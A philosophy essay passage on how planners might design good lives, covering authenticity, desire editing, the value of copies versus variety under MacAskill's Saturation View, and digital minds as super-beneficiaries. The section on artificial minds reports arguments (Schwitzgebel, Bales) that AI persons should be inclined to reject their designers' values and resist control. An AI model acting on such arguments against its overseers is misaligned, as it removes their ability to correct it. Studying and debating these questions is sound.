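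This reply is good but limited. It does not excuse Beth's brainwashers, who destroyed values she already had, or make all starting values equally acceptable. The farmer's daughter can meet a travelling musician, lose interest in apples and leave home. If nothing Nora could learn or experience would ever weaken her love of trees, she lacks a freedom that the farmer's daughter has.

Nora would lack it just as much if a freak accident had produced her with the same fixed desire. Another of Mele's cases supports this. A goddess called Diana creates an embryo with a make-up that will lead the resulting man, Ernie, to perform a certain action thirty years later. She never interferes again, and he grows up and makes decisions like anyone else. If Diana had made him by chance, his upbringing and his powers of reflection would have been the same. Diana's plan may well have been wrong, but it is hard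 to see how it could make Ernie's values less his own. Nora needs the ability to revise her values, whoever or whatever gave them to her.

### When the adviser always knows best

A person may see the world accurately and have values of her own but still have little to do with how her life turns out. Joseph Raz, who describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives, imagines a man trapped for life at the bottom of a pit. He has enough food, but he can decide only when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. People in a well-designed world might be in a milder version of his position, even with endless options, if a machine always knew which option was best.

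Suppose Nora is wondering whether to leave the orchard and train as a teacher. Her adviser knows her thoroughly and predicts, correctly, that by her current values a life at the orchard would be worth 70 and a life as a teacher 80. If she refuses to listen so that the decision will be entirely hers, she may end up with a life worth 10 less, which seems a lot to give up for independence. People often follow a doctor's advice without feeling that the doctor is living their lives for them. Nora's values still affect the result, since the adviser would have recommended the orchard if she had cared less about children.

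But relying on the adviser for everything would be different. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), granted that someone might be guided along a good path without using his own judgement, but questioned what he would then be worth as a human being. Mill thought that judgement, like a muscle, develops only with use. A perfectionist can therefore regard constant reliance on the adviser as a loss even if every decision improves. A hedonist will disagree, unless the reliance bothers Nora. If the adviser also carried out every decision for her, she would have something close to Nozick's result machine.

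Some decisions would remain, however good the adviser was. L. A. Paul points out that some choices, such as whether to have a child, can change what a person cares about. Nora might come to value patience with children most if she taught, and solitude most if she stayed. Each life would then be better by the standards she would have while living it. If her present values don't favour either set of standards, the adviser can describe both futures in perfect detail and still be unable to say which is better for her, so she has to decide what sort of person to become.

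For other decisions, the adviser could explain its reasons and let her decide, or wait until she asked. Either approach would slow her down and lead to some mistakes, but she would understand her own life better.

### Rewriting desires at will

If Nora could edit her own mind, she might seem to have complete authorship, because she could choose even her starting values. Some edits are easy to defend. A smoker who deletes his craving for cigarettes gets the will he wanted to have, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would if he could delete his own craving. The smoker uses a settled desire to remove one that obstructs it.

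Editing desires becomes a problem when Nora can change all of them, because she needs some basis for deciding which to keep. Suppose she removes her restlessness so that she can enjoy pruning for longer. Travel no longer attracts her much, so her curiosity about other countries becomes a distraction, and she removes that too. Then she sees little point in her foreign friends. Each step makes sense by her standards at the time, but the Nora who took the first step might be appalled by the last.

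Nora will stop editing herself when she no longer wants to change anything, and the surest way to reach that point is to become content with whatever she happens to be. Free editing may therefore favour stable desires over ones that are good to have. The man in *Permutation City* who arranged to be fascinated by carving table legs may have ended up in a similar state. Making Nora wait a year before each edit would protect her from passing moods but not from gradual drift.

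Frankfurt's later work suggests another loss. He came to think that people care most about what they cannot help caring about, as parents cannot help caring about their children, and that these limits give a person's will a definite character. Someone who could drop any concern as soon as it became inconvenient would have no concerns of this kind. She could still choose to keep loving her daughter, but this would always be one option among others.

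Charles Taylor explains in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) why more choice doesn't necessarily make a life more authentic. He takes seriously the ideal that each person has their own way of being human and can miss it by conforming. But he argues that people undermine this ideal when they suppose that choosing something makes it worthwhile. Someone may be the only person with exactly 3,732 hairs on their head, but they can't make this important by deciding that it is. If choice were the only source of importance, no option would be more worth choosing than another, so it would hardly matter what anyone chose. Taylor therefore holds that an authentic life needs standards that don't depend on choice, which people might find in history, nature, God or the needs of others.

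On this view, Nora can make herself want to count blades of grass, but she cannot make the counting important. If a child next door needs a teacher, Nora has a reason to help. Editing her desires cannot remove that reason, though it might stop her from noticing it. A desire theorist will reply that importance comes from what people want, so a desire to count grass is as good as any other if it is strong and stable enough. That reply is hard to refute, but it doesn't help Nora with the problem that editing created, which is how to decide which desires to install.

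Part of Taylor's view supports the idea that an authentic life can be designed. If some things are worth valuing regardless of what anyone chooses, a person can value them authentically even if someone else introduced her to them, as people do when they inherit a craft or a religion. But Taylor also thinks people discover who they are in conversation with others, including those they struggle against. A planner who gave people the right values ready-made, in a world where everyone agreed, would deprive them of that conversation.

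### Minds that can question their design

The designer's options are clearest with artificial minds. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) discusses AI systems that would deserve as much moral consideration as human beings. People might be tempted to make such systems into cheerful servants. Steve Petersen has argued that this would not be wrong if the servants enjoyed their work and their desires could survive careful reflection.

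Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. Their first example is a talking cow from Douglas Adams's comic fiction that longs to be eaten and would be upset if the diners ordered salad. The cow seems to consent, but it doesn't recognise that its life matters more than a brief pleasure for people who are no more important than it is. They conclude that designers should give any mind with the moral standing of a human an appropriate sense of its own worth. A robot butler that would burn off its legs to make its owner smile also lacks that sense.

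Schwitzgebel and Garza find another case harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to leave on a three-day scientific mission into the Sun, which will destroy it. It knows that its makers gave it this ambition, and it joyfully approves of their choice. A human scientist might think such discoveries worth dying for, so Sun Probe doesn't obviously lack self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets others with different values and slowly decides to become a solar scientist, eventually making the same dive for the same reasons. By then the two probes may be identical except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chooses more autonomously because it has had time to consider other ways to live.

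| Case | In touch with reality? | Endorses its values? | Has had a fair chance to question them? | Shapes its own life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of the experience machine | No | Usually | Perhaps, before plugging in | Only by choosing the experiences |
| A Beta in *Brave New World* | Mostly | Yes | No | Very little |
| Beth after the brainwashing | Yes, though not about her own past | Yes | No | Yes, but guided by values others gave her |
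| Sun Probe | Yes | Yes | No | Only within its mission |
| Second Probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend that any artificial mind able to reflect on its values as humans do should have an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change them. Designing for this is not contradictory, just as parents can raise a child to ask awkward questions that are still the child's own.

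But a designer could give a mind the ability to reject its values without any inclination to use it. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, considers Klara, the devoted robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Perhaps she could reject her role in some sense, but she would never dream of wanting anything for herself. Schwitzgebel therefore requires that a mind be inclined, as well as able, to reconsider its designer's values, and that it be inclined to resist oppression. He adds that nobody should be able to guarantee its conclusions in advance. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, likewise argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

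Ruling out guarantees is difficult if the designer is very good at predicting. Suppose a planner can choose among 1,000 possible minds, knows that 400 of them would eventually give up orchards for something else, and creates only the other 600. Each of the 600 thinks honestly about how to live, is free to leave, and decides to stay. Like Ernie, each owes its existence to someone who knew what it would do. This needn't make its decision any less its own, if it would have left on discovering a good reason to. But the planner can't cite 600 satisfied gardeners as evidence that gardening is a good life, because it created only minds that would agree. To get unbiased evidence, it would also have to create some of the 400 that would leave.

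Openness to new values isn't much use without the freedom to act on them. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, who has cleaned up after students in his university's cafeteria since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam enjoys the job, likes talking to professors about ideas, and rides his motorcycle in the desert at weekends. A robot could reasonably choose a similar life, but it would quit if conditions became bad, and it wouldn't hand over its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. The planner therefore has to provide other jobs and places to live, and accept that some minds will take them.

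Artificial minds that are free to explore their values might adopt abhorrent ones. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether the freedom should extend that far, and they note that the same question is difficult for human children. They admit that such minds would be less useful and more dangerous to people than minds with fixed values, so it might be wise never to create them. Schwitzgebel would allow exceptions in an emergency, for example if only a safe and obedient artificial person could save humanity.

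A planner might hope to avoid most of the trouble by educating one mind properly and then copying it. Once Second Probe had made its decision, the planner could produce 300 duplicates, each with the same convictions and apparent memories of forming them. But none of the duplicates went to school or met anyone who disagreed with them. They resemble Mele's minutelings, imaginary beings created fully formed, with false memories of a past. If Parfit is right that psychological continuity is what matters, the duplicates may inherit Second Probe's reflection along with its memories. But if a mind has to have done the reflecting itself, each duplicate needs its own chance to reconsider. With a twenty-year education and a three-day mission, almost all the resources spent on each probe would go into letting it make up its mind, and some of the 300 would probably decide not to go.

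## Is the thousandth copy of a good life worth as much as the first?

Suppose a planner gives every mind it creates a fair chance to question its values, and gets everything else right too. It builds 300 identical towns where people climb real mountains, love their friends as individuals and decide for themselves how to live. Nothing random happens, so the towns stay identical. Each town has an Anna, who thinks hard about her life and reaches the same conclusions as the other 299. The Annas are all happy, and none knows about the others. Someone might still feel that the planner should have built 300 different towns. It is hard to say why, since no Anna would have had a better life if the other towns had been different.

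### Two principles that favour copies

In April 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published the Saturation View, which he had developed with Christian Tarsney, as a draft paper for Forethought. He begins with two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives, hardly any two of them alike, and some are slightly better off than others. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but all of them are exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better. Most theories of population ethics imply the opposite, because they include two principles:

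- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is the better world.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Three people are enough to show how the principles work together.

| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| Variety | A painter at 10, a sailor at 9, a teacher at 8 |
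| Improved Variety | The same painter, sailor and teacher, all at 10 |
| Homogeneity | Three copies of the painter, all at 10 |

Improved Variety is better than Variety by Pareto, because the sailor and the teacher gain and the painter loses nothing. Improved Variety and Homogeneity are equally good by Anonymity, because each has three people at 10. So Homogeneity is better than Variety. This follows even if nobody could create Improved Variety, since the argument only compares it with the other two. The argument also doesn't rely on adding up welfare. As a shorter Forethought article points out, the average view and critical-level views also favour Homogeneity, and so do egalitarian views, since a world of copies is perfectly equal.

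Anonymity reduces each world to a list of welfare levels, so it makes no difference whether the second person at 10 is a sailor or another painter. MacAskill therefore restricts both principles to worlds that contain the same kinds of lives. He can then agree that raising the sailor to 10 is an improvement if she remains a sailor, but deny that a second painter at 10 would be equally good.

One reader of Forethought's replies to comments suggested that copies might not live as well as the original. If friends have to differ, a world containing only Annas would have no friendships, so the planner would have to copy whole communities. The reader didn't find endless copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied world. Some of the distaste for Homogeneity probably comes from imagining its people as lonely or bored. The 300 towns are a fairer test because every Anna there has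 a Ben.

### Why variety might matter

In a passage MacAskill quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom and spends the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience." Most people find this future dismal, but variety may appeal to them only because it is useful. Varied societies learn more, and variety is a sensible hedge for people who are unsure what is valuable. MacAskill accepts both points but thinks they don't fully explain variety's appeal.

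In his first argument, MacAskill describes a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt so far. A civilisation could create it, but another moment would be very slightly better for the same resources, so the civilisation produces that one over and over and the first never happens. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss. Plato and Leibniz had a related thought, that a perfect God would create many kinds of worthwhile life and not only the best kind.

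A commenter on Forethought's summary of the paper applied the same argument to torture, saying that nobody would add the worst possible torture to a series of slightly milder ones for the sake of variety. This is a weak objection, because MacAskill doesn't think variety makes bad things better. More troublingly, the commenter also suggests that people have enjoyed variety so often that they may be unable to set that enjoyment aside, even in a thought experiment where nobody gets bored.

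MacAskill also appeals to choices within a life. Offered an extremely long life, most people would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Some utilitarians think an impartial judge should assess a world as if she were going to live every life in it. If she would want variety among her own experiences, she should want it among lives too. One participant in a discussion of Forethought's replies didn't share the premise, and said they would choose the better experience every time if they could remember neither.

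MacAskill's next argument is about being first. Reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth, much as Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than its replicas. But the first explorers also had a harder journey than people who later flew there. A better comparison is Robert Scott's party, which arrived five weeks after Roald Amundsen's by a different route. Lederman, who denies that being first has any value of its own, could say that coming second took nothing from Scott's achievement. MacAskill can accept this, because his argument requires only that the second arrival added less to the world than the first. But the example probably doesn't support that claim if the two journeys were equally impressive.

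### The nine-cell model

On the Saturation View, every experience belongs to a type, which depends on qualities such as its mood, complexity and content but not on how good it is. Some types are closer together than others; awe at a mountain is presumably close to awe at a cathedral and far from amusement. An experience adds intensity to its own type and to nearby types, in proportion to its welfare.

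A saturation function then converts the intensity at each point into value. The function is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds less value than the one before, and bounded, so the value at any point can approach a ceiling but never reach it. The value of the world is the sum of these values over all the points, minus a similar sum for bad experiences. MacAskill compares this to lighting a colour wheel with many small lamps, where each increase in current brightens a lamp by less than the last.

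His simplest model has nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for experiences that are clearly good or bad, and the centre cell for experiences barely better or worse than nothing. Welfare in an outer cell spreads equally over that cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally. Welfare in the middle cell of a side therefore spreads over six cells, and welfare in a corner cell over four. The saturation function is x/(x+1), so an intensity of 1 is worth 0.5, an intensity of 3 is worth 0.75, and a cell's value always stays below 1.

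Suppose a world has 60 units of welfare, all of the type in the middle of one side. Six cells get 10 units each, and each cell is worth 10/11, so the world is worth about 5.45. With W units of this type, the world is worth 6W/(W+6).

Now suppose the 60 units are divided equally among the eight outer types. With the overlaps, each corner cell gets 7W/96 = 4.375 units, each side cell W/8 = 7.5 and the centre 5W/24 = 12.5. The saturation function converts these amounts to values of about 0.814, 0.882 and 0.926, so the four corners, four sides and centre are worth 7.71 in total.

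| Total welfare | Value with one type | Value with eight types | Gap | Welfare with which eight types match one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 0.49 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 | 2.26 | 15 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 | 2.91 | 19 |

The gap grows because the uniform world's six cells approach their ceilings while the varied world still has room in nine. When there is little welfare, every cell is far from its ceiling, so it matters less where the welfare goes. As the total rises, the uniform world approaches 6, the varied world approaches 9, and the gap approaches 3. The last column shows how much welfare a planner should be willing to give up for variety in this model. A planner with 600 units in one type could give up almost 97% of them, spread the rest over eight types, and have a world just as good.

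In the model, the thousandth copy adds far less value than the first. If each copy has 6 units of welfare of the same side type, the nth copy adds 6/(n(n+1)). The first adds 3, the second adds 1, the tenth adds about 0.05 and the thousandth adds about 0.000006.

MacAskill doesn't think copies lose value this fast. He prefers a function that stays almost straight until it nears its ceiling, such as x/(1+xᵏ)^(1/k) with a large k. Suppose k is 10 and each copy adds 0.001 to the intensity at some point. The 500th copy then adds 99.9% as much value there as the first, the thousandth adds 47%, and the two-thousandth adds about 0.05%. MacAskill suggests that the actual numbers might be far larger, so that a type gets halfway to its ceiling only after trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. In that case 300 identical towns would be worth almost exactly 300 times as much as one. The claim that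 the planner has already wasted most of its towns therefore requires copies to lose value faster than he thinks they do.

MacAskill's last reason for valuing variety is that it helps with other problems in population ethics. The total view implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of wonderful lives, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In the nine-cell model, barely good experiences affect only the centre cell, so they can never be worth more than 1 in total, while a varied world of excellent experiences can approach 9.

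A commenter on Forethought's summary called this ad hoc, since there might be as many kinds of barely good lives as excellent ones. MacAskill replies that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good version. That is fairly plausible for single experiences but not for whole lives, because a life can contain every kind of joy and enough misery to cancel nearly all of it. He accepts that his view may favour a huge population of such lives. He also says theorists may choose the map of types partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but if they do, avoiding it is weaker evidence that the map is right.

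### Repeating the universe

In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers a cosmos that begins with a Big Bang, ends in a collapse, and might then repeat exactly. He sets out four views of what the repeats would be worth. If one run is worth 100, the four views compare as follows.

| View | Two runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 100 | 100 |
| Linear value | 200 | Infinite |
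| Diminishing returns | Between 100 and 200 | Finite or infinite |
| Loss of value | Less than 100 | Worse still, perhaps infinitely bad |

To choose among them, Schwitzgebel imagines a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes and is delighted each time by the same reeds and the same passing fish. If someone stopped it and explained that it was repeating itself, it would still have every reason to go round again. Schwitzgebel concludes that repeats do add value. He allows that the first lap may be special, though he wonders whether this is just market thinking, since a billion *Mona Lisas* would each sell for very little. He accepts diminishing returns, but endless repetition is still infinitely good if the value of an extra lap doesn't keep shrinking towards zero.

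That condition separates him from MacAskill. If every further copy adds at least 60, a thousand of them add at least 60,000, but on the Saturation View the total value of any number of copies can't exceed the ceiling. The goldfish example doesn't settle which view is right, because stopping the fish deprives it of laps it would have enjoyed, whereas nobody misses out if the planner never builds the 300th town. The fish also chooses between another lap and nothing, while MacAskill's long-lived person chooses between repetition and something new. Someone can consistently prefer another lap to nothing and a different pool to another lap.

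Both philosophers assume that a second copy has an experience of its own. In a 2006 paper, *Quantity of experience*, Nick Bostrom asked whether two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences or one. He called the one-experience view Unification and argued against it. If Unification were true, the other 299 towns would add no experience, and torturing an exact copy of an existing victim would add no pain.

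MacAskill tried to explain the value of variety with Unification, which implies that an exact copy of a life adds no value. He disliked the result, because a copy with slightly different wallpaper would still have its full value, and the ideal future might then contain countless lives that differed only in their wallpaper. On the Saturation View, the two copies have almost the same value. This seems right, because people who object to a monoculture want lives to differ in more than trivial details.

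### Is it bad for someone to have copies?

Variety may also be good for the people in a varied world. In *Individuality as difference*, Guy Kahane imagines the Identicals, who share the same looks, personalities, pasts and thoughts. Nature happened to produce them that way, without anyone copying them or forcing them to conform. Kahane thinks something is badly wrong with their lives, even though most theories of well-being imply that those lives are marvellous, since the Identicals choose freely, are true to themselves and live happily. If one Identical among thousands became strikingly different, the world would hardly be more diverse, but the change would be momentous for that person.

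Kahane thinks choosing a friend from a crowd of Identicals would be like picking a tin from a supermarket shelf. The friendship could become deep, but it would never have mattered which of them one approached. His objection isn't that the Identicals are replaceable, since someone who loves one of them could still refuse another as a substitute. He counts only differences that have to do with something valuable, such as finding a new way to write a novel, and not differences like unusual fingerprints. The first valuable differences matter most, and he thinks that having too few of them may be positively bad.

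If Kahane is right, a planner can have a reason to prefer variety without giving up the total view or Pareto. Suppose a copied life would otherwise be worth 90, but being indistinguishable from everyone else reduces its value by 20. Different lives worth 80 would then be better than copies worth 70. Hedonists will deny that there is any loss, because the Identicals don't feel it. It is also unclear why resembling other people should make someone so much worse off if she is content and has never wanted to be different.

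Even if that loss is real, a planner could mostly avoid it while copying whole towns. Suppose the 300 towns each have the same 5,000 residents, no two alike within a town. Each Anna then has 299 doubles, but she differs from the other 1,499,700 people. Kahane suggests measuring individuality by adding up a person's differences from everyone else, and Anna would probably score very high on that measure. His argument gives the planner a strong reason to vary the people within each town, but much less reason to vary the towns.

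### Would uniqueness be a reason to destroy copies?

Bradford argues in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* that the idea that being unique makes a good thing better conflicts with the plausible principle that people have some reason to bring about whatever is valuable. A toothbrush that comes out of the factory shaped like a corkscrew is unique but still no good, so uniqueness can at most increase value that something already has. But if it does, there is some reason to destroy all but one of the surviving Stradivarius violins, because the last one would be unique. Bradford thinks there is no such reason at all.

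A defender of uniqueness might answer that uniqueness adds very little value, so the loss of the other violins would easily outweigh the gain. Bradford replies that such a tiny increase couldn't explain why people would have so much more reason to protect the last Stradivarius. Irreplaceable value can explain this without giving anyone a reason to make violins rare.

For people, the conflict would give the planner some reason to kill 299 Annas so that the last could be unique. The Saturation View doesn't have this implication, because on that view value depends on the range of good experiences in the world, and removing a good experience can't increase that range. Suppose the nine-cell model contains ten lives of the same type, each with 6 units of welfare. If nine of them disappeared, the part of the world's value that depends on the remaining life would rise from about 0.05 to 3, but the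 world's total value would fall from 5.45 to 3.

### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. In the nine-cell model, for example, suppose eight people, one of each outer type, each have 7.5 units of welfare, so the world is worth 7.71. If they all switch to the same side type and each rises to 8.25 units, everyone is 10% better off, but the value of the world falls to 5.5.

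MacAskill replies that variety is a feature of the world as a whole, and that he never claimed it had to benefit anyone. People who value a forest or a work of art for its own sake already think that a world can be better without being better for anyone. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who accept such values. The eight people could reasonably ask why they should give up a tenth of their welfare for a pattern that none of them enjoys.

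He also compares the people in a world to moments in a life. Someone who chooses varied experiences makes some moments less good than they could have been, and this gives no grounds for complaint. But Anna can't complain about a quieter afternoon because she benefits from the whole arrangement, whereas nobody lives in all 300 towns. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life. Readers who find that plausible have a good reason to accept the comparison, but for everyone else Thornley's objection stands.

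The view can also favour helping someone with an unusual life over someone worse off with a common one. MacAskill tries to avoid this by applying the view to particular goods, such as experiences and achievements, rather than to whole lives. People with unusual lives would then have no general priority, but a rare pleasure could still take priority over a more important but more common one.

### An experience is no worse for having happened elsewhere

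Suppose Anna has a wonderful evening and then learns that a copy of her had the same one last week. A participant in the discussion of Forethought's replies said they would refuse to believe their own experience counted for less, because they had felt how good it was. MacAskill can agree that the evening was just as good for Anna and deny only that it added as much to the value of the world. By the same reasoning, the seventeenth Anna's friendship with her Ben is as good for them as the first pair's was for the first pair, even if it adds slightly less to the total.

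It is still odd that the importance of creating a happy life should depend on people nobody will ever meet. MacAskill argues that this dependence is limited because each experience affects only a tiny region of the map, so ancient Egyptians or distant aliens affect a new life's value only if their experiences closely resemble those in the new life. He also thinks that if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would be natural to prefer something new. That preference seems reasonable when choosing which of two societies to create, but it is a much weaker reason to care less about a famine. A commenter on Forethought's summary also notes that nobody can find out what distant aliens have experienced.

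An infinite universe makes the difficulty worse, because every type of experience may already have occurred infinitely often. In the simplest version of the view, further good experiences would then add nothing. MacAskill leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that each experience would still add an infinitely small amount. The total view also has trouble here, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged. But feeding a hungry child does something important for that child, and it would be strange to call it almost worthless because other children have been fed elsewhere in the universe.

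### Common suffering

If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, each further victim of a torture that many have already suffered makes the world only slightly worse. Suppose a torture lowers each victim's welfare by 6 units, all of one side type. In the nine-cell model, the first victim lowers the value of the world by 3 and the hundredth by about 0.0006. One barely good experience worth 0.009 adds about 0.0089, if no other good experience affects the centre cell. Creating the hundredth victim along with that small pleasure would therefore make the world better.

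MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers objections of this kind the strongest against his view. With his preferred saturation function, the problem would arise only with astronomical numbers of similar victims. A participant in the discussion of Forethought's replies worried that the suffering of factory-farmed animals would count for less, since so many of them suffer in similar ways. If saturation takes trillions of trillions of trillions of cases, their suffering would still count almost in full, but in a large enough future, the suffering of additional victims would count for much less.

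MacAskill could let suffering add up without limit while good experiences saturate. Every victim would then count fully, but a tiny risk of sufficiently vast suffering could outweigh the near certainty of a wonderful future. He rejects this because one of his aims is to avoid such fanatical conclusions. He also mentions a version with many types of good experience and only one type of bad. This avoids implying that a hell with varied tortures is worse than one with a single torture, but it doesn't make later victims count for more, since every torture would be a near-duplicate of every other. Letting suffering add up seems the best of these options for anyone whose main concern is the victims, even though it leads to fanaticism.

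### Should anyone map value at all?

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects measuring and scoring possible experiences. The essay compares value to the knowledge behind prices, language and the common law, which works through people's interactions without anyone having to assemble it. On this view, people discover what is worth caring about by living their own lives, and a planner could not map value because it exists only in that process.

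This is a strong objection to filling in the map from above. Nobody knows how many types there are or how far apart they are, and the answers affect every calculation. If all eight outer types in the model were one type, the varied world would be a monoculture too. MacAskill admits that, for now, types and distances are mainly mathematical devices for producing plausible verdicts. But people can judge that 300 different towns would be better than 300 identical ones without being able to measure the difference, just as they can see that two sisters are alike without being able to measure the resemblance.

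Leaving people to make their own discoveries would not guarantee variety either. MacAskill points out that if many people each look for the best life, they may all settle on the same one. He suggests that variety could be a public good, like clean air. People might all prefer a world in which different groups live very differently, even though each group would do best for itself by choosing the most popular life. They could agree to divide the possible ways of life among themselves. But someone who took up sailing because there were already enough painters would be choosing her life to add variety, which is a strange way to find out what is worth caring about.

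## Would a much larger future contain more of these goods?

A very large future could contain distinct people rather than copies. Suppose a planner creates two billion of them, houses them in pairs of neighbours who are likely to get on, and provides schools, cafés and free evenings. The planner still can't create the friendships directly, but if 60% of the billion pairs become close, the world gains 600 million friendships.

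The planner doesn't know which pairs will become friends, but it can predict the number of friendships about as well as a factory manager can predict output. If each of a billion pairs has an independent 60% chance, the total will almost certainly be within 50,000 of 600 million. Achievement works the same way. Any climber may fail, but a planner who builds enough mountains can count on many ascents.

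A larger population also makes it easier for people to find others who share their interests. If one person in a million shares Anna's passion for medieval bells, a town of 10,000 probably has nobody else who does, while a world of ten billion has about 10,000. A large population can also support orchestras and research fields that a small one couldn't. These gains shrink as the population grows, since Anna can't befriend 10,000 people and would hardly notice if there were ten times as many.

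This is a strong case for scaling, but the prediction depends on each pair's chances being independent of the others'. If the planner's schools leave children unable to trust anyone, that same mistake will probably spoil all billion friendships.

### Aiming at something else

A guest who tries to be spontaneous usually seems stiff. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed such cases in *States that are essentially by-products* (1981) and in a later chapter with the same title. He defined these as states that come about only through actions people take for other ends, because trying to produce them directly prevents them. His examples include spontaneity, sincerity and authenticity. If achievement and friendship were like this too, a planner who aimed at them might prevent them.

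Aiming at achievement mostly doesn't get in the way of it. A climber can set out to achieve something, as long as she picks a mountain and then concentrates on climbing it. Aiming at authenticity is more likely to undermine it, because someone who keeps checking whether her tastes are really her own is paying attention to herself instead of the music she might have liked.

Hildebrand's *The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship* attributes to Stocker, Setiya and Velleman the view that true friendship comes mainly from regard for the other person, without outside goals, and argues against it. Suppose a widower joins a choir because he is lonely, and a year later he crosses the city every week to visit another tenor in hospital. By then, loneliness needn't be his reason for visiting.

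Even where Elster is right, the difficulty is mainly for the person who wants to be in that state. An insomniac can't fall asleep by trying, but a nurse can help by dimming the lights and quietening the corridor, because her efforts don't keep him awake. People can sometimes do the same for themselves. The blog post *essential byproducts* (2006) describes a hypothetical egoist who brainwashes himself into becoming an altruist and lives more happily, but only because he no longer acts for his own benefit.

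A planner is in the nurse's position, except that the residents may find out what it is doing. Anna has little reason to mind if she learns that the planner put Ben on her street because they were likely to get on, but if she learns that it told him to be nice to her, she may reasonably wonder whether he is her friend.

Some conditions therefore work only as long as people misunderstand them. Elster (1986) gives a political example in *The Market and the Forum*. Tocqueville recommended juries partly because they educate the jurors, but Elster argues that jurors will learn from a trial only if they believe it has a more important purpose than educating them. A country that no longer needed juries could hardly announce that it was keeping them to improve the jurors. Similarly, a planner can openly build football pitches, because footballers already know that nobody needs them to score, but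 it can't openly invent useless jobs to make people feel useful.

### Nozick's framework for utopias

Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and he ended the book with a way to provide the conditions people need without choosing their lives for them. He thinks no one kind of society would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and the many others he lists, so he proposes a framework in which people can form whatever communities they like, try to attract others, and leave. Nobody may force a vision of utopia on anyone else. A community can have strict rules that the framework could not impose on everyone, as long as its members chose to join.

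Nozick describes a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world into existence and live there, but everybody in that world can do the same. Someone who imagines a thousand adoring servants will soon be alone, because the servants will imagine better worlds and move to them. The worlds that last are those whose inhabitants can't imagine a lasting alternative they would prefer. He thinks a similar process, in which people try many communities and abandon the bad ones, is more likely than a single designer to find good ways of living.

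The framework suits all three goods fairly well, since people choose their own projects, companions and values. But leaving a community is harder in practice than in the thought experiment. Someone who moves to a better one may have to leave her friends behind, even if she makes new ones there. Children also grow up in places they didn't choose.

A planner who creates digital minds could also get around the right to leave by designing minds that never want to leave. Nozick anticipated this in his thought experiment, where nobody may imagine people whose description guarantees that they most want to stay. A real framework for digital minds would need a similar restriction on their designers. Otherwise, it would protect the freedom of people who had been made unable to use it.

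### Minds that gain more than humans do

A planner might also create minds that get more out of the same conditions. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways to make one. Some of these depend on a particular theory of well-being. Very intense pleasure, for example, matters most to hedonists. Others, such as a low cost of living, matter under almost any theory. They argue that digital minds could also surpass humans in the goods on objective lists.

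Virtue is one example, since a digital mind could start life with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motivation to do right, whereas every human adult has done something wrong. Achievement is another. Digital "super-achievers" could do very well on Hurka's measure because they could pursue ever more elaborate plans without losing interest or concentration. The seven-goal branching plan in Hurka's simple model scores about 2.4 per goal. A plan of the same kind with ten levels has 1,023 goals and scores 9,217, or about 9 per goal. One enormous project can therefore be worth far more than many small ones with the same total number of goals.

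Bradford's account is less favourable to super-achievers. A mind whose motivation never flags may never have to force itself to continue, so it may not exert the effort that Bradford thinks makes achievement valuable. A designer could restore the effort by making the mind struggle, but the mind would then lose the tirelessness that made its plans impressive.

Faster thinking should help digital minds form friendships sooner. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, two such minds could spend the 200 hours that Hall associates with close friendship in twelve minutes. Friendship between such a mind and a human would be difficult, because an hour's conversation would feel to the digital mind like almost six weeks of waiting and listening.

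But fast minds might not last long. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead owners to delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones. However intelligent it is, a mind that exists only to complete one task has no long-standing friendships and little opportunity to change its plans.

Shulman and Bostrom also ask what size a mind should be. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, a planner who wants the most welfare should make many tiny minds. If it grows faster, the planner should make a few giants. Suppose a mind's welfare equals its resources raised to the power of 1.5. With a million units of resources, a single giant would have a welfare of one billion, while two half-sized giants would have about 707 million in total. A hedonist planner should therefore make one, but on an objective list theory the planner should make two if friendship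 would add more than 41% to each one's welfare.

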